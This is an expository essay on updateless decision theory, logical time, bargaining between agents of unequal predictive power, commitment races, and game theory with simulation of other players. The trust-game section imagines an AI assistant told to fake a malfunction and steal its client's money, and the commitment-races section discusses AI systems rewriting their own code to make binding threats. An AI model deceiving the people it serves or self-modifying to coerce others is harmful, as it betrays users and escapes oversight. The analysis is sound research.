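The weak predictor succeeds because the agent chooses its policy early enough for the predictor to reproduce that choice. *In Logical Time, All Games are Iterated Games* (Demski, 2018) calls this kind of ordering *logical time*. A computation is later in logical time than the computations whose results it depends on, regardless of clock time. If a chess player imagines moving a bishop, follows the imagined game to a loss and decides against the move, that decision is logically later than the imagined game. Demski offers the idea as an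 aid to intuition and isn't interested in defining it formally.

An agent that reasons by proof can be later in logical time than another either because it can search longer proofs or because it has stronger axioms. This is why LaVictoire's two proof systems could give the predictor an advantage in one of these respects and the agent an advantage in the other. Logical induction more or less merges these two dimensions of logical time. An inductor that runs long enough learns to predict what stronger axioms would prove, so extra computing time substitutes for extra axioms.

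Even when the predictor can't make up for its lack of time with better axioms, it can still learn any habit that the agent reliably keeps to, as in the repeated version of Drescher's problem. But any forecast it makes without running the whole computation has some chance of being wrong.

The title of Demski's post refers to how such forecasts work. An agent in a single prisoner's dilemma can look at smaller versions of the game, including ones in which both players have had less time to think, and treat them as earlier rounds. It can then play tit-for-tat, cooperating at first and afterwards copying the other player's last move. This gives two agents who meet only once a reason to cooperate that players normally have only when they meet repeatedly.

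It gives them no assurance that they will, because in repeated games almost any pattern of play can be stable, including one in which both players nearly always defect. One commenter also asked when two agents would have reason to use compatible notions of logical time. This matters a great deal for partners who have never met, because if one counts a certain imagined game as the previous round and the other doesn't, they may punish each other for defections that only one of them recognises.

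### How early is early enough?

Demski calls policy selection "just a dirty trick", because its result depends on f and the theory gives no rule for how fast f should grow. If the agent chooses too late, it already has information that it would do better not to use. Suppose that f(n) is n to the power of 3/4 instead of the logarithm. At problem 1,048,576, the agent chooses its policy at stage 32,768, long after the predictor stopped at stage 1,024. The beliefs the agent uses to choose can now include the prediction. Two-boxing looks $1,000 better, as in Drescher's original problem, and the predictor leaves the box empty.

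If the agent chooses too early, its beliefs may be nonsense. Suppose an inductor needs 1,000 stages before its beliefs about such problems are any good. An agent using the 3/4 power reaches that stage by problem 10,000, while one using the logarithm reaches it only at problem 2¹⁰⁰⁰, a number with 302 digits. The proofs about policy selection hold for both rules in the limit, but they give little assurance about how well an agent will choose before then.

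The choice of f also determines which weaker partners an agent can trade with this way. A partner that can compute past stage f(n) can find out the agent's policy by repeating its reasoning. One that can't compute that far has to predict the policy from general patterns, and the agent may have worked out that partner's choice before settling on a policy. A stronger agent that wants to trade with very weak partners therefore has to commit to a policy after very little computation.

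The problem is worse in Demski's flower-planting example. A creator examines an agent's code and runs the agent only if it will predictably plant flowers. The agent dislikes planting flowers but would rather plant them than never exist. If it chooses a policy before it knows whether it exists, it will choose to plant. But if it starts with facts about itself that let it infer that it exists, no f is early enough, and it may decide that planting is pointless.

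Stuart Armstrong asked whether the agent could look for such problems at the very beginning and decide what to do as soon as it found one. Demski answered that the agent's initial beliefs are too limited to recognise them. Some information also can't be classed simply as something to use or something to ignore. A policy can give it some weight in one decision and none in another, which is why Demski has the agent use its early beliefs to choose among whole policies.

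### Would more layers help?

Demski ends his post by asking whether there is a principled way to avoid both mistakes. Years later Richard Ngo suggested adding a layer. The agent would use the inductor's beliefs at stage f(f(n)) to decide how to use its beliefs at stage f(n), and use those to decide how to act on its beliefs at stage n. If f is the base-2 logarithm and n is 1,048,576, the three stages are 4, 20 and 1,048,576.

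Demski thought it better in principle to respect human intuitions about which facts an agent should be updateless about. An AI that updates too little could end up controlled by beings that people don't think exist, because it would still make concessions to possibilities that more thought would have ruled out. If it updates too much, it would lose the chance to cooperate with similar reasoners elsewhere in a multiverse, which is the most ambitious form of acausal trade.

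Martín Soto, who had worked on the problem with Demski, agreed that extra layers help in particular cases by giving the agent more chances to avoid harmful knowledge. But the first layer then has even less information, and a foolish choice at stage 4 can spoil every later stage. Soto thought the general problem has no solution, because an agent can know exactly which information to use only if it has already thought hard, and so absorbed that information, or was lucky in its starting beliefs.

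Soto's *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (2024) gives the argument at greater length. Learning a fact helps an agent in every situation where it needs that fact, but can hurt it where others respond to how it would use the fact. The agent can't avoid this problem by learning everything and then deciding what to use. If the procedure that decides depends on all the information, others can exploit that dependence as before; otherwise, the agent is still making the decision without some of the information.

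Yudkowsky objected that updateless agents don't need to avoid learning, because they respond to each new fact in the way their past selves would have wanted. Soto accepted this description but said that the difficulty remains, because the past self still has to decide, from its own beliefs at the time, which later actions should depend on which facts. Two agents with different starting beliefs may choose policies that work badly together, and no rule for choosing a policy works for all starting beliefs.

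Another commenter proposed that an agent should update on everything it calculates and be updateless only about what it observes. Such an agent never has a reason to think less. But this also fairly describes the agent Dai and Drescher started with, so it would two-box against a weak predictor. The commenter was willing to accept some such losses and hoped the agent could avoid others by binding itself in advance. Soto replied that it would have to bind itself before it had thought much, which brings back the question of when to choose.

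Soto seems right that no rule can suit every possible set of starting beliefs, but that is a demanding standard, and Soto grants that much better results may be possible for the beliefs agents actually have. In one reply, Soto even thought it likely that nearly all deliberation is mostly safe, for reasons specific to our world. Soto also mentions unpublished work by a researcher known as Diffractor, in which updateless policies are fairly easy to compute and do well in the long run, as long as not too many facts are harmful to learn. Newcomb's problem with a weak predictor is one of the easier cases, because the only thing the agent needs to learn early is that predictable one-boxers find full boxes. In a trade, the partner also has its own interests and policy, so the agent has more to learn before it can choose well.

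### A bridge the agent won't cross

One problem defeats policy selection whatever f is. In Troll Bridge, an agent gets 10 for crossing a bridge safely and 5 for staying put. A troll blows up the bridge, leaving the agent with nothing, exactly when the agent crosses because it is exploring. An agent that deliberately decided to cross would be safe. Demski, crediting the main ideas to "Sam", sketches why it never does:

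1. Suppose that by stage f(n) the inductor had a proof that crossing pays nothing.
2. The agent would then choose a policy of staying put. If it crossed anyway, it could only be exploring, so the troll would blow up the bridge and crossing would indeed pay nothing.
3. So if there is a proof that crossing pays nothing, crossing pays nothing.
4. The agent can follow this reasoning, and by Löb's theorem it can then prove outright that crossing pays nothing. It stays put and gets 5.

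This is the same problem as Slepnev's spurious proof. Here, the troll's punishment makes the absurd conclusion true. A slower-growing f only delays the failure, because any f that keeps growing eventually reaches a stage where the proof is available.

Christiano doubted the argument and suggested testing it on a market in which a trader with 90% of the money favors crossing. Demski expected that trader to lose its money as soon as the proof appeared, at least if the inductor immediately assigns probability 1 to proved statements. He had not checked the sketch in detail and agreed that somebody should. If the argument holds, an agent that selects its policy early avoids knowing its partner's choice too soon but can still reach mistaken conclusions about its own choice.

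### Two agents that choose at different stages

When two policy-selecting agents play a prisoner's dilemma, each one's early beliefs have to account for the other's policy, unlike in Newcomb's problem, where the predictor has no policy to choose. Demski guesses that a plausible outcome is NicerBot, a strategy that cooperates with a probability slightly above its late estimate of the probability that the other player will cooperate.

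The payoffs used earlier, 5, 3, 1 and 0, show why this might work. Suppose first that the other player exactly matches one's own probability of cooperating, q, and that the two random draws are independent. One's average payoff is then

3q² + 5q(1 − q) + (1 − q)² = 1 + 3q − q²

This rises from 1 at q = 0 to 3 at q = 1, so full cooperation is best. But matching alone could leave both players stuck at a low q, since each would only copy the other. The small addition pushes q up and also creates a small incentive to defect occasionally. If NicerBot adds 2 percentage points, a player who cooperates 98% of the time still gets full cooperation and averages 3.04. Demski therefore didn't regard a pair of NicerBots as strictly stable, but thought play might hover near full cooperation.

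That picture assumes that the two agents choose their policies at comparable stages. Demski remarked that the situation would probably shift dramatically if they had different f, but did not pursue the point. The case of different f matters most for unequal partners. Suppose that a strong player can reach stage 1,048,576 and a weak one stage 1,024. If the strong player chooses its policy at stage 20, the weak one can repeat the calculation and see whether the policy is to reciprocate. In the earlier example, reciprocating benefited the strong player only if the weak one could predict its policy with more than two-thirds accuracy. Choosing early could raise that accuracy from little better than a guess to near certainty.

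But the weak player can also fix its policy at an early stage. If it does so at stage 10, the strong player may know that policy by stage 20 and choose a response to it. In some games, the player that commits earlier in logical time then has the advantage, even if it is much weaker.

### Would the agent keep its policy?

A partner that relies on an early policy also has to trust that the agent won't rewrite it later. By stage n, a strong agent knows far more than it did when it chose the policy, and it may be able to alter its own program. Demski and colleagues say that an agent's design *tiles* if an agent with that design doesn't prefer to change it, and they prove some results about when the designs of updateless agents tile.

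Two versions of updateless decision theory (UDT) differ in what the agent chooses. UDT 1.1 chooses the whole policy that looks best according to the prior, while UDT 1.0, Dai's original version, chooses only its response to the observation it has received. The difference matters when an agent has to coordinate with itself. Suppose it must press a red or a green button twice, with its memory of the first press erased, and it gets $10 for green both times, $5 for red both times and nothing for a mixture. UDT 1.1 chooses green twice, but UDT 1.0 may press red if it thinks its other press was probably red.

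The theorem for UDT 1.1 assumes only that payoffs depend on the agent's outward behaviour. Every policy that involves rewriting the program has a counterpart that behaves identically without rewriting anything. Both get the same payoff, so no rewriting policy can be strictly better. Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying, because one vast calculation fixes every action in advance and the agent never has to trust a later decision.

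The assumption also excludes a weak predictor that runs an agent's program for N steps and then gives up. An agent that needs more than N steps to decide would have good reason to make itself faster.

A UDT 1.0 agent has separate decisions to trust, and the strongest theorem needs more assumptions. Each rewriting may fix only one other action. The agent must know the rule it will use to choose, and it must expect its later choice to be at least as valuable as the best combination of actions it could identify now. Demski and colleagues compare this last assumption to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what the move is. An agent still uncertain about the results of its own calculations can't generally know how good its later choice will be.

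They then use a variant of counterfactual mugging to ask how an updateless agent should treat its poor early beliefs. The coin has an unknown bias, and the agent first sees some practice flips. On heads it must decide whether to pay $10, and on tails it may receive $100. In one version, Omega rewards the agent on tails if it would have paid on heads after seeing the *same* practice flips. The agent should then use the flips to estimate the chance of heads, and pay if that chance is below 10/11. In the other version, the chance of a reward equals the agent's overall probability of paying, across all the practice flips it might have seen, so the agent should ignore the flips and pay.

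So whether an agent should use a piece of knowledge depends on whether its partner's prediction takes that knowledge into account. This looks like a better guide than a single cutoff stage, because the agent could keep learning about most things and hold back only where the prediction didn't follow what it had learned. But nobody has made the idea work for logical inductors, where it isn't clear what counts as an observation. The natural candidate is the agent's complete list of beliefs at a given stage, but a statement of the whole list would be longer than any statement on it. Demski and colleagues describe a modified inductor, due to Sam Eisenstat, that assigns probabilities to such long statements. Diffractor's *UDT1.01 Logical Inductors and Implicit Beliefs* has the early inductor produce an algorithm for answering questions from its later self, instead of a fixed table of probabilities.

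According to Demski's *Understanding Trust Project Update* (2026), a follow-up called *Communication & Trust* relaxes some of the earlier assumptions. Any action may now have some chance of disrupting the agent's own computation, whereas rewriting was previously treated as a special action that always succeeds.

*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* (2026) addresses the chess-move assumption. The proof still holds if the agent's estimate of its later choice may be too low by ε, and the agent's preference for rewriting itself is then at most ε. The paper then uses the learning model from *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023), which aims to avoid the usual assumption that an agent can perform every relevant computation. In this model, hypotheses consist of recommended actions and promised payoffs, and the agent tests the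 promised payoffs against what it receives. Over many rounds, the average error shrinks to zero.

An agent's average error can shrink to zero while errors keep occurring. If the agent made an error of size 1 in rounds 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, it would have made 100 errors by round 10,000, for an average of 0.01. A partner in a single trade could not know whether this was one of the bad rounds. The result also assumes that the agent's choice in one situation carries no information about its choice in another. The write-up also guarantees the best outcome without this assumption if the agent must explore, but exploration caused the trouble in Garrabrant's Newcomb-like problem and in Troll Bridge.

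Demski has meanwhile given lower priority to the search for a perfect decision theory. *Abram Demski*, a profile from the research mentoring programme MATS, describes a newer project on when one logical inductor should trust another, for agents that do update on what they learn. In *Coherent Care* (2026), Demski still argues that updateless theory identifies the best way for an agent to decide if its beliefs match the problem it is in, but only once somebody has supplied a prior. Demski considers this a real drawback and leaves open which mathematical truths the prior should already contain. In policy selection, f determines this by default, since the agent's policy can reflect only what the inductor has learned by stage f(n).

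## Dividing ten dollars with a partner who can predict you

A weaker player that settles its choice early can sometimes do better than a much stronger one. Soares and Fallenstein illustrate this with a game between a human and an updateless agent that has enough computing time to simulate the human completely. Each player writes down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player gets the number of dollars they wrote down. Otherwise, neither gets anything.

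The human doesn't really know how the agent works, but has heard that it is a very powerful predictor. If the human writes 9, the agent will foresee this and write 1, because any other number would earn it nothing. The human therefore writes 9 and gets nine dollars, despite having far less computing time than the agent. Soares and Fallenstein find it unsatisfactory that greater predictive power can harm an agent, and write that the human's inability to predict the agent almost seems to provide an "epistemic high ground".

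The game has been attributed to Slepnev's 2011 post on Drescher's problem. Dai later said the citation looked wrong because he couldn't find the game in that post. As far as he knew, he had invented it himself as an example of a problem that updateless decision theory seems to handle poorly.

### Eleven stable ways to split the money

A pair of choices is an equilibrium if neither player could gain by changing only its own choice. All eleven splits of the full ten dollars, from 0 and 10 to 10 and 0, are equilibria. With 9 and 1, for example, a player who asks for more pushes the total above 10 and gets nothing, and a player who asks for less gets less. If both players ask for 10, both get nothing, but this is also an equilibrium because neither can earn anything while the other claims the whole sum. No other pair is an equilibrium. If the total is below 10, either player could gain by asking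 for more, and if it is above 10, at least one could gain by asking for less.

A $5–$5 split is no more stable than a $9–$1 split, and the rules of the game don't favour either. The split the players reach depends on what each expects the other to do.

*Agent-Simulates-Predictor Variant of the Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2015 forum post, shrinks the game so that the numbers run from 0 to 3. If each player considers only 1 ("cooperate") and 2 ("defect"), the payoffs in dollars are:

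| | Other writes 1 | Other writes 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Write 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 2 |
| Write 2 | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

One commenter objected that this isn't really a prisoner's dilemma, because a player who is certain that the other will defect does best by cooperating, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma defecting is always better. The closest standard game is Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve. Another commenter noted that the games differ slightly, because a driver who swerves would prefer the other to swerve too, but a player who writes 1 gets $1 either way.

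The objection is correct, and the simulation causes a different harm here than in Dai's prisoner's dilemma, where it led both players to defect. In the ten-dollar game, the stronger player learns the weaker player's move and gives way, so the weaker player can safely demand more. None of the money is wasted, but the weaker player gets nearly all of it.

The stronger player's predictions don't have to be perfect for this to happen. If they are right with probability p, writing 2 in the small game earns $2p on average and writing 1 earns a certain $1, so 2 is better when p is above one half. If a wrong prediction in the ten-dollar game leads to a clash, demanding $9 earns $9p on average, which is better than a certain $5 when p is above 5/9, or about 56%.

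### Why it hurts to know the number

Once the human has written 9, the prediction helps the agent. It gets $1, while an agent that guessed and wrote 5 would get nothing. The agent is harmed because the human knows it will predict the human's choice and respond to it. A human who didn't know about the agent's abilities might write 5, or even 4, and leave the agent the rest.

Dai's example of rock-paper-scissors shows that moving second, in the logical sense, can be an advantage, because every move in that game has a reply that beats it. In the 2009 discussion, Yudkowsky suspected that moving second was always a disadvantage. It is a disadvantage in the ten-dollar game, where the best reply to a high demand is a low one.

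Economists knew of this effect long before anyone applied it to programs. In *An Essay on Bargaining*, Thomas Schelling (1956) argued that the power to constrain an opponent may depend on the power to bind oneself, and that "in bargaining, weakness is often strength". In one of his examples, a buyer values a house at $20,000 but wants to pay only $16,000. The buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party, agreeing to forfeit $5,000 if the price is higher than that. Buying the house for even $16,001 would then cost the buyer $21,001, which is more than it is worth, so a seller who knows about the bet must accept $16,000 or lose the sale.

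Schelling also imagines a culture in which everyone treats the words "cross my heart" as absolutely binding. Whoever makes the first firm offer wins, because the other side can only take it or leave it. But if the two sides bargain by letter, each may sign a binding offer before the other's arrives, and then there is no sale. The advantage may then lie with a party the other side knows can't receive messages, since no letter can deter that party from signing.

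In the ten-dollar game, the agent can compute the human's number, but the human can't compute any of the agent's decisions. Some commenters in the 2015 discussion saw this as ordinary commitment. One pointed out that the same thing happens if a player shows their number and leaves the room. Another objected that the human simply makes a move, without any binding commitment. Both have a point, because the human only makes a private decision, but the agent's ability to predict it makes it as effective as a public commitment.

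Another commenter said that a rock on the accelerator would beat any intelligent driver at Chicken. Others replied that the rock wins because it has nothing to lose, which is similar to the earlier argument about the cardboard player. But unlike a rock, a human who cares about money may respond to the agent's policy. A human who expected the agent to refuse a demand for $9 would have a reason to ask for less.

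The political scientist Steven Brams studied the same effect, with a god in place of the program, in "The Paradox of Omniscience and the Theory of Moves," a chapter of his book *Superior Beings* (1983). In Chicken, a human who knows that the other driver is omniscient can decide not to swerve. The omniscient driver foresees this and has to swerve to avoid a crash.

Brams counts 78 distinct games in which two players have two moves each and rank the four outcomes without ties. The paradox can arise in Chicken and five others, where the human gets their best outcome and the omniscient player gets something worse than its own best. In two more, the human can force an outcome that ranks higher for the human than for the omniscient player, although both would prefer another outcome they can't reach. Like the ten-dollar game, the paradox requires the human to know that the other player is omniscient.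 Brams suggests that the omniscient player may do worse because it knows the future.

Brams also proposed that the paradox can be resolved if the players can keep responding to each other's moves after their first choices. If each looks ahead to where these moves will end, the outcome in which both swerve can be stable. Jordan (2023), in *Game theory and omniscience*, disagrees and argues that the paradox has no resolution in normal games. Acausal trade seems closer to Jordan's case, because partners who never meet can't respond to each other's moves. Such an agent can still choose in advance how it will respond to what it foresees.

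### Refusing demands above five

A commenter in the 2015 discussion asked why the agent doesn't modify itself to always write 9. This would earn $9 from a human who foresaw it and wrote 1, but nothing from one who had settled on a higher number. A more moderate policy is to refuse any demand above 5. If the agent foresees a demand of 5 or less, it writes the remainder of the ten dollars. If it foresees a higher demand, it writes 5, which takes the total above 10. A human who knows about this policy does best by writing 5.

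An agent that refuses a demand of $9 loses the $1 it could have had. An agent that treats the human's number as settled will therefore never refuse, but one that chose its policy before computing the number may. A policy of refusing earns the agent more only if enough humans respond to it by demanding less.

As a constructed example, suppose a fraction p of humans adjust to the agent's policy, writing 5 if it refuses higher demands and 9 if it gives in. The rest write 9 regardless. An agent that refuses earns $5 from each human who adjusts and nothing from the others, for an average of 5p dollars. An agent that gives in always faces a 9 and earns $1. Refusing is better when p is above 0.2. If half of humans adjust, refusing earns an average of $2.50, compared with $1 for giving in.

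Outright refusal works best against extreme demands. If humans would demand only $6 from an agent that gives in, giving in would earn the agent $4, and refusing would be better only if p were above 0.8.

The human Soares and Fallenstein describe seems to belong to the group that doesn't adjust. That human has heard only that the agent predicts well and assumes that every good predictor will give in. If the agent refused, both players would get nothing. As with the reciprocating player in the earlier prisoner's dilemma, the agent benefits from its policy only if the weaker player's expectations depend on what that policy is.

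### Accepting an unfair demand some of the time

A less costly policy is to accept high demands just rarely enough that the partner gains nothing by making them. Arbital's *Ultimatum Game* describes this policy for a related game, in which a Proposer offers a split of $10 and a Responder either accepts it or leaves both with nothing. A causal Responder will accept $1, so a Proposer who knows this offers $1. An updateless Responder can get $9 from a causal Proposer who can predict it, by refusing anything less.

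If both players follow logical decision theory, neither has an obvious way to commit before the other. Arbital reports no formal solution but gives an informal suggestion by Yudkowsky. A Responder who considers $5 fair should accept every offer of $5 or more and accept a lower offer, q, with probability

(5 / (10 − q))^1.01

Without the exponent, a Proposer who kept d dollars would succeed with probability 5/d and average exactly $5, whatever d was. The exponent of 1.01 makes each higher demand slightly worse than asking for $5. In the ten-dollar game, the human's number takes the place of the Proposer's share:

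| Human writes | Agent accepts | Human's average | Agent's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100% | $5.00 | $5.00 |
| 6 | 83.2% | $4.99 | $3.33 |
| 7 | 71.2% | $4.98 | $2.14 |
| 8 | 62.2% | $4.98 | $1.24 |
| 9 | 55.2% | $4.97 | $0.55 |

Demanding 9 stops being profitable once the agent accepts that demand less than 5/9 of the time. The agent must choose at random, and the human must be unable to foresee the choice. Otherwise, the human would demand 9 only when the agent was going to accept.

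The main advantage of this rule over outright refusal is that small disagreements do little harm. If one player thinks $5 is fair and the other $4.99, outright refusal could leave both with nothing, but under this rule they nearly always reach a deal. In the constructed example, the agent would average 5p + 0.55(1 − p), which is better than giving in when p is above about 0.1. Only half as many humans have to adjust as under outright refusal.

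The rule still wastes money. When the human writes 6, the two players together receive $8.32 on average, and the rest goes unclaimed. Yudkowsky proposed the rule in response to Stuart Armstrong's proof that no bargaining solution can always avoid waste without giving someone a reason to lie about their preferences.

The rule also discourages high demands by only a very thin margin. Suppose that the human can't tell agents that follow the rule from "doves", which accept any offer. A demand of $9 earns an average of $4.97 from agents that follow the rule and $9 from doves, so it beats a certain $5 if even 1% of agents are doves. Arbital suggests that the presence of some doves could justify harsher refusals. In one set of experimental results that it reports, people did refuse more harshly, accepting $3 only 45% of the time and $1 only 20% of the time, so Proposers who demanded $9 averaged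 $1.80. If agents refused that often, a demand of $9 would beat a certain $5 only if more than 44% of them were doves.

Arbital makes an exception for unfairness that nobody designed. A farmer shouldn't reject a field because it yields an "unfair" amount of grain. But someone who faces a robot that rejects anything below $9, and believes somebody designed it that way, should offer $9 at most 55% of the time. People seem to make a similar distinction, since they accept $2 far more often when they know the experimenter didn't allow the Proposer to offer more.

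A strong agent could try to apply this exception to each human. It has enough computing time to simulate what a human would have written if the agent's policy had been different, so it could give in to those who would write 9 regardless and refuse the rest. In the constructed example, this would earn it 5p + (1 − p), or $3 when half of humans adjust, compared with $2.50 for refusing everyone. But humans who learned of this would have a reason to make themselves unable to adjust, and if they all succeeded, the agent would earn only $1 again.

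### Racing to commit first

The human's demand and the agent's refusal policy both work best if the other side takes them as given. *The Commitment Races problem* (Kokotajlo 2019) describes the resulting contest. Kokotajlo uses "consequentialists" to mean agents that look only at the expected consequences of their actions and ignore how their options came about. Kokotajlo calls them bullies because they threaten anyone who is likely to give in without retaliating, and cowards because they give in to credible threats. Each therefore wants to commit before it learns what the others have committed to. If two of them play Chicken, the first to throw out the steering wheel wins, but if both do so without knowing the other has, they crash.

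Each agent learns about the other on its own timeline and gives way to the commitments it has learned about so far, so "first" here refers to something like logical time rather than clock time. Two agents can therefore be in a race without ever meeting, and an agent can lose by thinking longer about the other. Kokotajlo compares becoming updateless to making many commitments at once. Agents would all benefit from learning more before doing this, but each can gain individually by doing it sooner.

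A race can end badly even if nobody is greedy. Kokotajlo imagines two AI systems that each commit to punishing bullies but define bullying slightly differently. One objects to any demand above the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two players' gains. The other objects to any demand above the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, which makes their gains proportional to the most each could hope for. Both solutions are standard proposals for a fair division.

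These standards can divide the ten dollars differently. Suppose player A values every dollar equally but player B has no use for more than $5. The Nash solution gives them $5 each. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives A twice as much as B, because A could gain at most $10 and B at most $5, so A gets $6.67 and B gets $3.33. If B insists on the Nash split and A on the Kalai-Smorodinsky split, they demand $11.67 between them and get nothing. If B instead applied Yudkowsky's rule to A's demand, they would reach a deal about 75% of the time.

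One objection is that no intelligent agent would make such a foolish commitment. Kokotajlo replies that the pressure to commit early may lead an agent to act before it is wise enough to see the danger. Another objection is that threats and costly fights are fairly rare among people. Kokotajlo answers that people can't bind themselves for life at will, while an AI system could by altering its code, and that it may be less restrained by concern for its reputation. On first learning about updatelessness, Kokotajlo resolved to be updateless from then on, but was later glad to have been unable to truly commit to anything. Kokotajlo describes the post's claims as weakly held.

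A reply from April 2025, *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, argued that an agent could resist this pressure by not simulating the other side until it had committed. Within days its author reported a potentially fatal flaw, but still hoped the solution could keep a small overlap between two commitments from causing disaster. In any case, if neither player simulated the other before committing, both would be in the position of Schelling's unreachable negotiator. Neither could pressure the other, but both could still write 6.

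### Would nine to one last?

Once the players have reached 9 and 1, neither can do better by changing its number alone. That stability is less impressive if both sides can choose policies in advance. Suppose, again for illustration, that a player meets partners of three kinds. A fraction y give in to any demand, a fraction f insist on 5, and the rest insist on 9. Demanding 9 earns 9y on average, because only the first kind accepts it. Demanding 5 earns 5(y + f). Demanding 9 is therefore better only if

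4y > 5f

Partners who insist on 9 don't affect this comparison, because both demands earn nothing from them. If 50% of partners give in and 30% insist on 5, demanding 9 earns $4.50 on average and demanding 5 earns $4. If the figures are 35% and 45%, demanding 9 earns only $3.15 and demanding 5 still earns $4. Demanding 9 is therefore better only when enough partners give in.

There may well be a supply of agents that give in, because giving in benefits each agent individually. When a partner insists on $9, an agent that gives in gets $1, while one that insists on $5 gets nothing. If humans judge strong predictors only as a class, each predictor would prefer that the others be the ones who refuse to give in.

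Letting humans examine the particular agent would reduce that temptation, but it would also change the order of play. *In Strategic Time, Open-Source Games Are Loopy* distinguishes games in which only one player can respond to the other's choice from games in which each can try to respond to the other's. The original ten-dollar game is the first kind. In the second kind, programs like those in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* can sometimes settle on a consistent pair of choices. But when several outcomes would be self-fulfilling, the designer has to specify which to prefer. The ten-dollar game has eleven efficient outcomes, and each side would like to rank first the one in which it gets 9, so being able to read each other wouldn't by itself make the players agree on 5.

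In *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, Soto worries that agents may differ in their ideas of fairness as well as in their starting beliefs, and has seen no convincing argument that most superintelligent agents would arrive at compatible ideas of fairness. According to Soto, Yudkowsky thinks they would very likely avoid commitment races. The ten-dollar game is an easy case because the players are in symmetrical positions and an equal split is an obvious compromise. Partners who offer different goods and value them differently may have no obvious compromise.

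Some current work tries to reduce the harm from clashes without settling what is fair. *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements research agenda* (2026), from the Center on Long-Term Risk, studies changes to the parties' strategies that would leave all of them better off than their original strategies would. In the ten-dollar game, for example, the players might agree to get $1 each whenever their numbers clash. If they still wrote the same numbers as before, neither could end up worse off, and both would be better off whenever they clashed. According to the agenda, however, the parties may not each prefer to adopt the same improvement, although DiGiovanni and colleagues have given conditions under which they would.

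If the human were guaranteed $1 after a clash, demanding $9 from an agent that accepts with probability a would earn the human 9a + (1 − a), or 1 + 8a, dollars on average. To keep this below $5, the agent would have to accept less than half the time, whereas 55% was low enough without the guarantee.

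## A trust game in which one player can pay to simulate the other

One player's skill at prediction lets its partner demand more in the ten-dollar game, but in other games it can leave both players better off. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) takes an ordinary two-player game and gives one player, the simulator, an extra option. For a fixed cost, the simulator can run the other player's program, learn exactly what that player will do, and choose its best reply. The simulated player either never learns of the simulation or can't react to it.

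This game belongs to ordinary game theory, not acausal trade, because the players interact, one of them can take the other's money, and neither treats its own choice as evidence about the other's. It is relevant here because it provides theorems about one-sided prediction, while the earlier cases mostly rely on single examples.

### Alice and the AI assistant

Alice has $100,000 in an account that pays no interest. A company called Bobble offers her an AI assistant to manage the money. If Bobble has instructed the assistant to cooperate, the deal makes a profit of $50,000, and each side gets half. But Bobble may have told the assistant to fake a malfunction and siphon off the whole $150,000. Alice can trust Bobble or walk out. For $7,000 she can also hire a programmer to run the assistant in a sandbox, an isolated test environment, and find out which instruction it has. The payoffs in thousands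 of dollars, with Alice's first, are:

| | Bobble cooperates | Bobble betrays |
|---|---|---|
| Trust blindly | 25, 25 | −100, 150 |
| Walk out | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Simulate, then choose | 18, 25 | −7, 0 |

Without the bottom row, Alice walks out. If Bobble betrays with probability d, trusting him earns her 25 − 125d on average, so she should trust him only if d is below 20%. But if there is any chance that she will trust him, Bobble does better by betraying.

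The bottom row doesn't lead to certain cooperation either. If Bobble always cooperated, Alice would save the $7,000 and trust blindly, and Bobble would then want to betray her. In the equilibrium with simulation, both players therefore randomise, and each one's probabilities leave the other indifferent between its options:

1. Alice is indifferent between trusting blindly and simulating when 25 − 125d = 25(1 − d) − 7. This gives 100d = 7, so Bobble betrays with probability 0.07.
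2. Let t be the probability that Alice trusts blindly, and suppose she simulates the rest of the time. Bobble gets 25 by cooperating and 150t on average by betraying. These are equal when t is 1/6.
3. Alice's average payoff is 25 − 125 × 0.07, or 16.25. Bobble's is 25. Alice would get nothing by walking out, so she has no reason to.

Kovařík and colleagues report the same figures. Alice loses money to theft only when Bobble betrays her and she hasn't run the simulation, which happens in about 1.2% of deals. The programmer's fee, which averages 5.83, accounts for most of the gap between her 16.25 and the 25 she would get from a trustworthy partner.

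The old outcome also remains possible. If Bobble betrays at least 72% of the time, Alice's expected gain from finding an honest assistant doesn't cover the cost of simulating, so she walks out without doing it. The option to simulate makes a better equilibrium available but doesn't guarantee that the players will reach it.

### Cheaper simulation, fewer betrayals

If simulation costs c thousand dollars instead of 7, the first step gives d = c/100. Alice's average payoff becomes 25 − 1.25c, which is positive as long as c is below 20.

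| Cost of simulation | Bobble betrays | Alice simulates | Alice's average | Bobble's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 15% | 5/6 of the time | 6.25 | 25 |
| 7 | 7% | 5/6 of the time | 16.25 | 25 |
| 1 | 1% | 5/6 of the time | 23.75 | 25 |
| 0.1 | 0.1% | 5/6 of the time | 24.88 | 25 |

Alice doesn't simulate more often as simulation gets cheaper. Her rate has to leave Bobble indifferent between cooperating and betraying, and the programmer's fee doesn't affect Bobble's payoffs. Bobble's rate of betrayal changes instead, because it has to leave Alice indifferent between simulating and trusting blindly. When simulation costs 7, she would average 23.25 if she knew Bobble's move for free and 16.25 if she trusted blindly, so knowing the move is worth exactly 7 to her. Kovařík and colleagues prove that this pattern is general. The equilibrium can jump at a finite number of threshold costs,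 but between them the simulator's strategy stays the same and the simulated player's changes linearly with the cost.

The pessimistic equilibrium still exists when simulation is free, provided Bobble always betrays. It disappears only if somebody pays Alice to simulate, in which case she always simulates and Bobble always cooperates.

Morgan and Vardy (2013) show that in many standard games, if the player who moves second must pay even a little to observe the first player's action, both get the same payoffs as if the action were unobservable, so the first player gains nothing from being able to commit. In the trust game, the occasional betrayals prevent this by giving Alice a reason to keep simulating.

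### Who gains from the option

The main positive theorem covers what Kovařík and colleagues call *generalised trust games*. In these games, if the simulated player could publicly commit to one definite move before the simulator chose, both players would do better than in any equilibrium of the original game. The only obstacle to cooperation is that the simulator can't rely on the simulated player. If simulating reduces the simulator's payoff by a small enough amount, such a game has an equilibrium with simulation that both players prefer to every original one. The theorem also assumes that when the simulator has several equally good replies, the simulated player is indifferent between them.

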